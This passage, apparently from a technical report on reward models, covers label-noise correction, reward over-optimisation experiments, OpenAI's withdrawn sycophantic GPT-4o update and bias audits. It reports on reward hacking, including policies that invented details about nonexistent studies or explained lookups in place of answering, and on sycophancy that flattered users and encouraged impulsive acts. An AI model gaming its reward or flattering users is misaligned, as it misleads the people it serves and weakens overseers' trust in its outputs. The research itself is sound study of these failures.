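Suppose one careful answer is labeled "bad", while very similar answers are labeled "good" and have high predicted scores. Matching the "bad" label to any of those predictions gives a high loss, and matching it to a low score elsewhere gives a large distance, so the solver tends to leave it out. Pan and colleagues set the share to keep at one minus Cleanlab's noise estimate, so this method partly depends on the first remedy.

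They tested it by flipping 20% of the training labels and measuring the mean squared error on unaltered test labels. Among the earlier methods, ILDE (2025) had the lowest error, sometimes tied with another.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 0.083 | 0.120 | 0.089 |
| Loss correction | 0.080 | 0.117 | 0.083 |
| ILDE | 0.066 | 0.108 | 0.062 |
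| SelectiveRM | 0.063 | 0.107 | 0.057 |

SelectiveRM clearly beats ordinary training, but its lead over the best earlier method is small. Its vectors in this test came from the reward model FsfairX. According to Zhang and colleagues, FsfairX was trained on a mixture that included all three datasets, so the vectors may already have reflected the original labels. This can't fully explain the improvement, because SelectiveRM also cut the error on PKU-SafeRLHF by 24% to 30% with vectors from Llama 2 and Qwen2.5 models.

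The effect on policies is less certain. With Qwen2.5-7B as the policy, the share of safe answers to 2,000 adversarial prompts rose from 72.7% with ordinary reward training to 74.5% with SelectiveRM and 74.0% with ILDE. Each figure has a sampling error of about one percentage point, so this test cannot show whether SelectiveRM is better than ILDE.

Pan and colleagues developed the method for errors that vary between inputs, but they tested it by flipping labels at fixed rates. When most similar responses have the same wrong label, a correct label looks like the error. They acknowledge that the method could fail on noise that resembles a consistent preference, and the implanted preference for bold text is noise of this kind.

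### Lucky wins among rare responses

A reward model can also overrate a poor response without any labelling errors. Suppose 100 poor responses each have a 20% chance of beating a reference answer, and annotators compare each of them with it only twice. On average, four will win both comparisons. A good response that wins 70 out of 100 comparisons scores 0.85 above the reference. The Bradley–Terry gap has no upper limit for a response that has never lost, so the four poor responses can score higher than the good one.

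A policy that looks for the highest score will favour the four lucky responses. Real reward models reduce this problem by sharing information between similar responses, but it can return for unusual responses with few close neighbours in the data. In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) identify such statistical accidents as a source of reward hacking, and they also describe the reverse problem, in which a few unlucky comparisons make a good response look bad. Their method, POWER, trains the policy to do well under pessimistic assumptions about the reward, and its guarantee compares the result only with policies that the data cover well.

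Filtering labels does not help here, because each recorded win may be someone's honest preference. The developer needs more comparisons of those particular responses, since millions of comparisons of other responses would leave the four lucky comparisons in place.

### When agreement removes a minority

Skywork's filter treats agreement with reward models and AI annotators as evidence that a label is correct. This is reasonable for catching factual errors, but legitimate disagreement can also produce labels that contradict the models. In the Pell Grant example, 60% of comparisons favour the answer without the grant, and the reward model scores it 0.41 higher. If a filter removes every comparison that contradicts this reward model, the 40% who wanted the grant explained disappear from the data. The remaining labels are unanimous, so training on them can widen the gap without limit. Flipping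 the minority's labels has the same effect.

Skywork's human checks suggest that this didn't happen often. If every flipped pair had been a 60:40 split, people drawn from the same population would have agreed with only about 60% of the flips, but the actual figure was 92%. However, a small number of the pairs could still have been contested, and evaluators from a narrow group might share the majority's view.

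AI annotators were less reliable on subjective pairs, where people were also more likely to disagree. When they relabeled human-verified pairs without guidance, they matched the human labels on 75% of objective pairs and 63% of subjective ones. With the full procedure, they matched 93% and 84%, compared with 81% and 76% for people working without AI tools. The AI annotators may have matched more of the subjective labels than people did because they had learned the verifiers' preferences, which other people need not share.

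The human annotators also filtered the pairs: they followed AI-written guidelines about what made a response good, prioritised objective and uncontroversial pairs, and discarded any they could not judge. *Skywork-Reward-V2* acknowledges that this approach may miss minority preferences. Most benchmarks would not reveal this, because they too favour pairs with a clear winner. On PPE Preference, which uses users' votes from the Chatbot Arena website, the standard 8-billion-parameter model scored 77.3, its lowest result on the seven benchmarks.

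In the researchers' early experiments, reward models trained on conflicting preference labels tended to learn spurious features such as text format. Stating the intended preference alongside each pair reduced this problem, much as written principles did for the HelpSteer data. The researchers left these results out of their main findings because they had not studied them enough. Still, the approach would let a reward model learn from both sides of a disagreement without treating either as an error.

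## The gold reward experiment: measuring over-optimisation

A reward model trained on carefully curated comparisons still has errors, and a developer needs to know how much a policy can be optimised against it before those errors do damage. Measuring this directly would require people to judge fresh responses at many points in training, for many reward models. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this expense by using a large reward model in place of human judges.

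### A reward model in place of the annotators

The three OpenAI researchers took the 6-billion-parameter reward model from the InstructGPT project as their gold model and treated its scores as the truth. A policy generated 100,000 pairs of responses, and the one with the higher gold score in each pair always counted as the winner. The researchers used 90,000 pairs to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, and the rest to test them. They then optimised a policy against each proxy, by best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and scored the resulting responses with the gold model, without ever training the policy on the gold scores.

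The gold model is usually much larger than the proxies. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which used the same design to test groups of reward models, explains that this size difference imitates the real situation, where human preferences are too complex for a reward model to capture fully.

Training raises the proxy score whether or not the answers improve, so a rising proxy score can't show that they are improving. Suppose the proxy score goes from 0 to 2 and then to 3, while the gold score goes from 0 to 1 and then down to 0.4. Judged by the proxy score alone, the model improved steadily, but the second stretch of training undid more than half of the gain in the gold score, so the developer should have stopped earlier.

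### Two curves

Gao and colleagues set the starting policy's average score to 0 and plotted the gold score against d, the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. Two formulas fitted the results:

- d(α − βd) for best-of-n sampling, and
- d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

In both, α reflects how quickly quality improves at first and β how strongly over-optimisation reduces it. With α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2, where the gold score is 1. This is a KL divergence of 4 nats (the unit when logarithms are natural), or about 147 samples per prompt. At d = 3, which takes about 22,000 samples, the gold score falls to 0.75. At d = 4 it is back to zero, so the selected responses are no better than the policy's ordinary ones, even though the proxy score has kept rising.

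The reinforcement-learning curve bends more slowly. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, it peaks at a KL of 7.4 nats and returns to zero at about 55. Its slope is infinite at d = 0, so the formula probably doesn't hold for very small changes to the policy.

The researchers chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and its predictions held for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β in both formulas. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved results, but repeating the same ones four times did not. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than one with 1.2 billion because it started better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL.

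Random error in the proxy explains only part of this. If the proxy score were the gold score plus independent noise, with the gold score and the noise normally distributed and equal in variance, the average gold score would rise half as much as the proxy score and would never fall. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, which is the coverage problem.

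We can also use their reinforcement-learning formula to estimate how much fresh comparisons might help. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, one long run to d = 4 ends with a gold score of 1.2. Four runs of distance 1, each with a new reward model, would gain 1 each, for a total of 4. This assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add, neither of which the researchers tested.

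### Why a KL threshold is a poor alarm

The KL at which the gold score peaks depends on the proxy, the amount of data and the method of optimisation, so a developer can't replace the gold model with a fixed KL limit. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL than best-of-n for the same improvement. A policy can also increase the KL harmlessly by changing its wording in ways that affect neither score, or do a lot of damage at low KL with a small, targeted change.

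*Whether or Where?*, by Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), includes an example in which only the reward model's input changed. A reward model from the Tulu family chose among the same 256 answers to each of 500 maths problems, with or without the question in its input. With the question, accuracy was highest at 64 samples (3.2 nats) and showed no statistically reliable decline after that. Without it, accuracy was highest at 4 samples (0.6 nats) and fell by 6 percentage points by 256. A threshold of 2 nats would have been needlessly strict with the question and too late without it.

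Even a small amount of optimisation against a proxy reward can lower true reward. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) shows this in a toy model small enough to calculate exactly. When the proxy overrated poor answers that the policy rarely gave, true reward rose from 0.31 to about 0.67 and later fell to 0.40. When the proxy's largest error was on an answer the policy already gave often, true reward fell from the start.

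A KL penalty doesn't solve this either. In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, it worked like stopping early, since the gold score at a given KL was the same with or without it, although they caution that other training settings might change this. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that if a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that their probability falls more slowly than exponentially as they get larger, some policies can earn arbitrarily high reward under a KL penalty while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models they measured appeared to have lighter tails.

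### More comparisons, slowly diminishing returns

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the curves depend on the number of comparisons. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) argue that with M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats, the best achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K).

The square root and the logarithm come from picking the largest of many random numbers. The best of m draws from a normal distribution lies at most √(2 log m) standard deviations above the mean, and close to that when m is large. M comparisons cover at most 2M responses, of which only a fraction p is relevant to any one prompt. A policy that stays within K nats can gain at most √(2K) standard deviations, whatever it knows. Whichever limit is lower applies:

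gain ≤ σ · √(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where σ is the standard deviation of the gold reward. With 10,000 comparisons and p = 1%, the data limit is 3.3 standard deviations, and spending more than 5.3 nats cannot raise it. Ten times as many comparisons would raise the limit to 3.9 standard deviations and justify about 2.3 more nats. Because p is a stylised quantity, the formula is more useful for adjusting a KL budget as data grow than for choosing one in the first place.

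A 70-billion-parameter gold model from NVIDIA labelled between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The researchers trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, ran best-of-n with up to 8,192 samples, and recorded the highest gold reward for each amount of data, M. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that reward, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a curve in M explained 57.1%. The √log M curve fit clearly better than the log M curve only for the two larger proxies.

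In a noisier version, Aouad and colleagues drew each label at random with Bradley–Terry probabilities, which left 33.6% of the labels contradicting the gold ranking. The slow growth persisted, but the fit was a little looser, and √log M no longer did reliably better than log M. This noise is milder than the 33.6% figure might suggest, because under Bradley–Terry most flips fall on pairs with similar gold scores, where picking the wrong winner does little harm. The same share of flips could do much more harm if they fell on pairs with large differences. The experiments included neither human labels nor actual policy training, so they support slow growth in general more firmly than the exact √log M form.

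### A plateau instead of a collapse

The familiar rise and fall of the gold score is less typical of recent experiments. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama policies against proxies from the same two families, with a KL penalty. Their gold reward was the average score of two Skywork-Reward-V2 models. They measured the share of the proxy's gain that the gold reward did not match. For example, if the proxy score rose by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1, the share would be 50%.

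By the end of training, this share was between 41% and 66%. In one run with a Qwen policy and a Qwen proxy, the gold score peaked at step 370 of 600 and then stayed flat while the proxy score kept rising. Across the main runs, the gold score ended at most 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. The researchers attribute this small drop to the KL penalty, and the drop was larger in an exploratory run with a weaker penalty. This fits the earlier finding that a penalty works like early stopping. The policy still raises its proxy score without improving the gold score, but it stops before the gold score falls much.

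Best-of-n failures also seem to be uncommon at modest scale. Gui and colleagues looked for them in public data covering maths, science, general knowledge, instruction following and code, and found only a few, all in code. But the data contained 32 responses per prompt, so a decline that begins at 100 samples would not show up.

Their theory explains why the curves can differ so much. If the reward model's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, more samples never hurt. With heavy-tailed errors, the selected response eventually becomes no better than a random one. If errors are larger for bad responses, selection can be worse than random even with normally distributed errors, because the highest scores go to bad responses with large positive errors.

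### Does held-out accuracy predict the outcome?

Developers would prefer to choose a reward model by its held-out accuracy, because measuring it takes much less compute than a full training run. But in earlier studies, accuracy did not reliably predict policy quality. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) found only a weak positive correlation between accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy, and *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found a negative correlation between RewardBench scores and policy quality among the top reward models.

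The answer depends on how the developer uses the reward model. *RewardBench 2* had 113 reward models each pick the best of 16 responses, and their benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the responses they chose. It also trained policies against 17 reward models with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement-learning algorithm. Of these 17, the reward model with the highest benchmark score (72.9) was also the best at picking from 16 responses, but PPO against it raised the policy's average on a set of tasks only from 54.1 to 54.5. A reward model with a benchmark score of 55.6 raised the average to 60.7, the best result. The reward model that scored 72.9 had the mismatch described earlier, since it started from a different model than the policy.

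In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) give another reason that accuracy is not enough. Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the gaps between them. They define reward variance as the variance of the scores a reward model gives to a policy's responses to a prompt. If a policy writes A and B equally often, scores of 1 and −1 have a variance of 1, and scores of 0.01 and −0.01 have a variance of 0.0001. The order is the same, but in the second case training pushes the policy only weakly towards A. Rescaling all the scores doesn't help if the large gaps occur only among responses the policy rarely writes.

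The paper proves that the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the inverse cube root of the variance. In the example, this multiplies the lower limit on training time by about 22. Best-of-n doesn't have this problem because it uses only the order of the rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

To test this, Razin and colleagues compressed the gold model's scores without changing their order, which gave a reward model with perfect accuracy and low variance. A 2.8-billion-parameter policy improved more slowly with this model than with proxies that ranked only 59% to 66% of the policy's own response pairs correctly. Across all the reward models, the gain in gold reward after one pass through the prompts had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The second correlation is negative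 partly because of the compressed model. The average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94. Accuracy matters more as training continues, because with a less accurate proxy the gold reward levels off sooner and may fall.

Accuracy also doesn't show which errors a policy will find. Both proxies in the rent-seeking experiments had a held-out accuracy of 79.8%. After training the policies, the researchers asked them ordinary factual questions and questions about studies, laws and towns that don't exist.

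| Policy | Proxy | Gain not matched by gold reward | Factual questions left unanswered | Invented details about nonexistent things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 41% | 10% | 97% |
| Llama | Qwen | 61% | 10% | 100% |
| Qwen | Llama | 43% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | Llama | 66% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy rewarded confident detail, so policies that already made things up often came to do it almost every time. The Llama proxy rewarded the appearance of diligence, so policies learned to explain how to look up an answer instead of giving it. The proxies' accuracy, which was the same for both, does not show either tendency.

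Held-out tests are still useful when other conditions stay the same. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons perform equally well under optimisation, regardless of their size or how much training data they had. Gui and colleagues tried a more targeted measure, based on the true quality of the highest-scoring responses. With 64 samples, the selected response comes from the top 1% of scores about half the time, and an average over all pairs gives little information about that region. Yet in their real data, the new measure was only about as good as ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where limiting the number of samples would help.

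### When the gold model is wrong too

The gap between proxy and gold scores shows how closely the proxy matches the gold model, so it can't reveal an error they share. Bleach dissolves wool, but if the gold model scored the bleach answer higher, the proxy would be trained to do the same. Both scores would then rise as the policy recommended more bleach. Gao and colleagues call the mismatch between gold labels and what people want the main limitation of their work. They add that reward models tend to resemble one another, so results with a gold model might not carry over to people.

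Later experiments reduce this problem but don't remove it. Wang and colleagues checked their two gold models against AI judges from the unrelated Gemma family. The judges agreed with the combined gold score on 85% to 86% of pairs, while the two gold models agreed with each other on 91%. The difference may come from the judges' mistakes, or from errors the gold models share because both learned from Skywork's curated comparisons.

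If the gold and proxy reward models share a blind spot, the gold score understates exploitation. A falling gold score is still a good reason to stop training, but a steady one could mean either that the answers are fine or that the gold model has made the same mistake as the proxy. To find out which, a developer needs a check that doesn't rely on a similar reward model, such as human judgments of the optimised policy's responses or an external benchmark with verifiable answers.

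## GPT-4o in April 2025: user feedback that rewarded flattery

In the gold reward experiments, a second evaluator could show when a rising proxy score no longer meant better answers. OpenAI had no such check for flattery when it updated GPT-4o in April 2025. GPT-4o was one of the models behind ChatGPT, which then had about 500 million weekly users. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users or agreed with them when they needed a correction, so OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

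OpenAI published a short account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April and a longer one, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), on 2 May. The rollout of the updated model began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night OpenAI tried to limit the problem by changing the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides flattering people, the withdrawn model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

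### A new reward and a weaker old one

OpenAI trains its chat models with several reward signals, for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. The weights on these signals shape how the model behaves. Developers often test many small changes separately and then combine them in one update. The April update combined changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data, among others. It also added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

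Unlike an annotator's comparison, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down rates a single answer, and it comes from the person whose belief or plan is at stake. Suppose a user plans to treat a wine stain on a wool carpet with bleach and asks how much to use. The user may immediately give a thumbs-up to an answer that praises the plan and gives a quantity, before the bleach has dissolved the wool. OpenAI wrote in its first account that it had focused too much on short-term feedback of this kind.

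According to the second account, the changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Changes that look harmless separately could have this effect when combined. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest answer 1 point above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the total reward 0.4 points towards flattery. After any one change, the honest answer still leads by 0.6. After all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and policy training with β = 0.1 would multiply the odds of the flattering answer over the honest one by about 7.

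OpenAI called its explanation an "early assessment" and said only that each change "may have played a part". It published neither the reward weights nor a comparison with a model trained without the thumbs feedback, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. It is also unclear how OpenAI used this feedback before the update. OpenAI first described it as a normal part of training, but later said that the update introduced an additional reward based on it. These accounts could both be true if earlier versions had used the feedback in another way.

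### The checks before release

OpenAI's offline evaluations used fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness, and the results generally looked good. None of the evaluations used to decide on a release tracked sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching related problems such as emotional reliance. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users seeking harmful help, but also covered high-stakes questions about subjects such as suicide and health.

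Expert testers then talked to the model to judge its behavior. Some said it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Finally, in A/B tests, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, choices in side-by-side comparisons and usage patterns. These users seemed to like it.

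OpenAI therefore had to choose between good test results and a vague objection. It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision. The results probably looked stronger than they were because the offline evaluations and the A/B tests agreed. But the offline evaluations did not test for flattery, and the A/B tests partly measured the same approval that training had rewarded.

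Suppose an update raises the share of flattering answers from 10% to 30%, and users give a thumbs-up to 60% of flattering answers and 50% of the others. The overall approval rate rises from 51% to 53%. A genuine improvement in the answers could produce the same rise. Testing more users would measure the increase more precisely but wouldn't show what caused it.

Experiments since then support the assumption that people approve of flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,604 participants in total. In one, participants imagined being the person whom most human judges had found at fault in a conflict, and read an AI response that either took their side or did not. In the other, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. In both experiments, average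 ratings of response quality were 9% higher for the sycophantic AI, and stated willingness to use it again was 13% higher.

In the live experiment, people who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right than the other group did and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Both groups described their chatbot as objective or fair about equally often, so asking users whether an assistant is biased might not reveal the problem either.

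The live experiment may exaggerate the preference for flattery. The researchers had told the comparison chatbot to treat users' actions as unjustified and morally unacceptable, so people might have disliked its hostility. The experiment with imagined conflicts is a fairer comparison, because its critical responses followed arguments that people had made. Both experiments asked participants what they would do but didn't track whether they came back. The version that Cheng, Lee and colleagues published in *Science* (2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants.

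### Do ordinary comparisons reward agreement?

The idea that human feedback teaches sycophancy predates the GPT-4o update. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 describe 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF using 23 features, such as whether a response was truthful or matched the user's views. They fitted a logistic model to predict the annotators' choices from these features, and it was correct on 71.3% of held-out pairs. Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which response annotators chose, though they also favoured truthful responses. No single feature changed the probability that a response was chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

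The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive response that endorsed the misconception above a correction without an explanation 95% of the time. A correction with an explanation usually scored higher than the sycophantic response, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic response still won 45% of the time. Optimising against this reward model with best-of-n sampling reduced two forms of sycophancy, while doing so with reinforcement learning increased some forms.

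Newer measurements also show a preference for agreeable answers, but it is smaller and less consistent than the usual explanation of sycophancy suggests. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for personal advice in three preference datasets. The preferred answers contained more emotional validation and more indirect language than the rejected ones, but they did not accept the user's framing of the problem more often.

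Agreeing with a user is often right, so a preference for agreement isn't necessarily a fault. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a language model to judge both whether each user's claim was valid and how much each answer agreed with it. The table gives the percentage of pairs in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the percentage in which it was less agreeable.

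| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers in the role of a user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators from five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, the preference for agreement is stronger when the user is right about a fact than when the user is wrong about a moral question. In Chatbot Arena, it is stronger when the user is wrong about a moral question. Chatbot Arena's votes are the closest of the three to ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because they come from real users on an open platform. These votes favoured agreement more strongly when the claim had higher stakes, with the gap rising from 7.8 points to 16.3.

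In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) conjecture that feedback favors sycophancy more when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, because that person is more likely to share the mistaken belief in the prompt. The difference between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment fits this, but the datasets also differ in their prompts, responses and instructions to annotators. A direct test would have both the prompt's author and an independent annotator judge the same answers. If the conjecture holds, thumbs feedback should be especially prone to the problem, since the prompt's author is normally the only judge.

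### How a small preference grows

As in the Pell Grant example, policy training can greatly enlarge a modest preference. In HH-RLHF, when two answers differed in how agreeable they were, annotators preferred the more agreeable one about 59% of the time. If nothing else distinguished the answers, a Bradley–Terry reward model would score the agreeable one 0.36 higher. Suppose the starting policy agrees with a false claim in 20% of its answers. With β = 1, the optimal policy would agree in 26%, but with β = 0.1 it would agree in 90%.

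Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that the optimal policy agrees with a false claim more often than the starting policy exactly when the average of exp(r/β) is higher for agreeing answers than for correcting ones. A few very high scores can dominate this average. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 10% score 2. Corrections score higher on average, and with β = 1 the share of agreeing answers falls from 20% to 13%. With β = 0.1, the share instead rises from 20% to almost 100%, because the policy concentrates on the few agreeing answers that score 2.

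The relevant measure of bias in the comparisons is the average log-odds that an agreeing answer beats a correcting one. Counting the pairs in which annotators usually prefer the agreeing answer can give the wrong sign. Suppose agreeing answers win 55% of the time in each of nine pairs and 1% of the time in a tenth. Annotators favour agreement in nine of the ten pairs, but the average log-odds is −0.28, so a Bradley–Terry reward that fits these preferences exactly would favour correction on average.

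The researchers tested how often real reward models score agreement above correction. They used questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model, and generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. On those prompts, sycophancy under best-of-n became more common as n grew, while on the others it became less common. This may explain the mixed results for Claude 2, since the overall effect depends on how many prompts of each kind a test contains.

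### Sycophancy from other sources

Sycophancy may also come from earlier stages of training. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters after each stage of training. The tests measured whether the models abandoned correct answers under pressure, echoed users' opinions or validated users in personal dilemmas. Before preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were after it. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 percentage points.

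These results weaken the claim that human preferences create most sycophancy, but they are less informative about the April update. None of the three models learned from ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and their preference training used direct preference optimisation or a variant of it. The example answers they imitated came partly from other language models that had already had preference training, so some sycophancy may have entered that way. The question about GPT-4o is also narrower, because it concerns why one version was noticeably more sycophantic than the previous one. Both the new reward and a change in the example answers could have contributed to that difference.

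Memory could have contributed too. OpenAI said that memory sometimes made sycophancy worse but that it had no evidence of a broad increase. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later placed a one-paragraph profile of a simulated user directly before the user's question. This raised the rate of inappropriate agreement in all 14 models, by an average of 7 points, from 0.3 for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person had little effect. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so the size of the effect in ordinary use could be quite different.

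### What OpenAI promised to change

In its second account, OpenAI committed to treating problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B results look good. It said it would give more weight to expert testing, add sycophancy evaluations to its release process, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before launch. It also promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

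In its first account, OpenAI had promised to give more weight to long-term user satisfaction. That might catch advice that users come to regret, such as using bleach on wool. It would be less effective against flattery that they continue to enjoy, and Cheng and colleagues' participants said they were more willing to return to the sycophantic AI. Volunteer testers could also miss such flattery if OpenAI only asks them whether they like the model.

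A sycophancy evaluation can avoid this by judging answers without asking the user. It needs to check whether the model should agree with the user's claim, because a test that only counts agreement would also penalise a model for confirming something true. The grader that Bhattacharjee and colleagues built does this, and its verdicts matched the majority of three human judges on 92% of 299 examples. Such a test would fail an answer that endorses bleach for a wool carpet, even if every user gave the answer a thumbs-up.

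## Bias audits: which surface features raise a reward model's score

A bias audit can check a reward model for problems such as sycophancy before any policy is trained against it, whereas the sycophancy tests that OpenAI promised are run on a policy after training. The auditor writes responses that differ in one respect, such as length or tone, and compares their scores.

### A bias or a real preference

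Longer answers often deserve higher scores because they contain more useful information. Suppose one answer to the carpet question recommends blotting with cold water, and a second adds that the user should test the detergent on a hidden corner first. Most people would prefer the second answer, so a reward model should score it higher. But if a third answer only repeats the first one's advice in twice as many words, scoring it higher than the first is a bias. An ordinary dataset contains both kinds of longer answer, so the correlation between length and score doesn't measure the bias alone.

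*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) calls a feature spurious if, among responses to the same prompt that match on every other tracked feature, the expected true reward doesn't vary with it. For example, length is spurious if extra words don't change the expected true reward of answers with the same information. But if the auditor doesn't track information, length may count as relevant because it correlates with information. Whether a feature is spurious also depends on which responses the auditor examines, since extra length might be useless in trivia answers but valuable in legal advice.

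### Testing one feature at a time

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) audited five reward models: three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the Allen Institute for AI, and an older, much weaker model built on DeBERTa.

For the length test, a small Llama model solved school maths problems from the GSM8K benchmark. The researchers kept one correct and one incorrect solution to each problem, averaging 171 and 184 words respectively. The Llama model then padded the correct solutions to an average of 477 words. The test measures how often the correct solution outscores the incorrect one, with and without padding. A reward model can give a correct solution a lower score when it is padded and still pass, as long as that score stays above the incorrect solution's.

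The hedging test puts "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer. Fein and colleagues argue that a direct correct answer should score highest, followed by a hedged correct answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and last a direct wrong answer.

The sycophancy test uses only questions for which the reward model already scores the correct answer highest. The researchers add a sentence in which the user suggests a wrong answer, then check whether that answer now scores higher than the correct one, which should never happen.

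| Reward model | Concise correct answer beats wrong one | Padded correct answer beats wrong one | Accuracy lost when the correct answer is hedged | User's wrong suggestion wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 points | 63.3% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 points | 43.1% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 points | 23.7% |
| Allen Institute, Llama 8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 points | 58.3% |
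| Skywork, Llama 8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 points | 30.8% |

DeBERTa has the familiar bias toward longer answers. It couldn't distinguish concise correct answers from wrong ones but chose padded correct answers 84% of the time. The four newer models err in the opposite direction, losing 7.5 to 25 points when the correct answer is padded. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data curated to remove a preference for length. Some of the drop could also come from mistakes the small Llama model introduced while padding.

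All five models give hedged answers lower scores, and the newer ones give them much lower scores. On multiple-choice versions of the maths problems, Skywork's Llama-based model scored a hedged wrong answer above the same answer stated directly in only 0.7% of cases. A policy trained with this reward model would rarely be rewarded for expressing uncertainty.

The sycophancy results need to be compared with results for cases where the user is right. The Allen Institute model favoured the user's answer 58% of the time when it was wrong and 99.6% of the time when it was correct, so it tended to score the user's answer higher in both cases. DeBERTa favoured the user's answer 63% of the time when it was wrong and only 60% when it was correct. Its rankings seem to change whenever the prompt changes, which is a different fault from sycophancy.

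Two further tests found biases that Fein and colleagues describe as new for reward models. One test moves the correct option among positions A to D in a multiple-choice question. On the maths problems, accuracy varied across the four positions with a standard deviation of 8 to 17 points for the newer models and 28 points for DeBERTa. On MMLU, a test of general and academic knowledge, the standard deviation for the newer models was only 1 to 5 points.

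The other test checks whether a reward model favours text that reads like the work of a particular language model. The researchers calculated how probable each of 4,800 responses was under ten language models. They then subtracted the median for the other nine models from each model's figure, which shows whether a response is unusually natural for that model. The correlations between this difference and reward were weak, averaging 0.08 to 0.12 in absolute value. All five reward models favoured text that was natural for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with correlations from 0.18 to 0.37. Skywork's two Qwen-based reward models did not particularly favour text that was natural for the Qwen3 models they were built on.

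This last test does not hold content fixed. If Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct happens to assign good answers a higher probability than the other nine models do, a sound reward model would show the same correlation. The evidence for a style bias is therefore weaker than the evidence for the other biases.

### Removing one direction from the activations

Fein and colleagues then tried to correct the biases without retraining. They average the internal vectors from which a reward model computes its scores, once over padded answers and once over concise ones, subtract the second average from the first, and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction p that roughly represents padding. The correction removes each response's component along p:

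h′ = h − (p · h) p,

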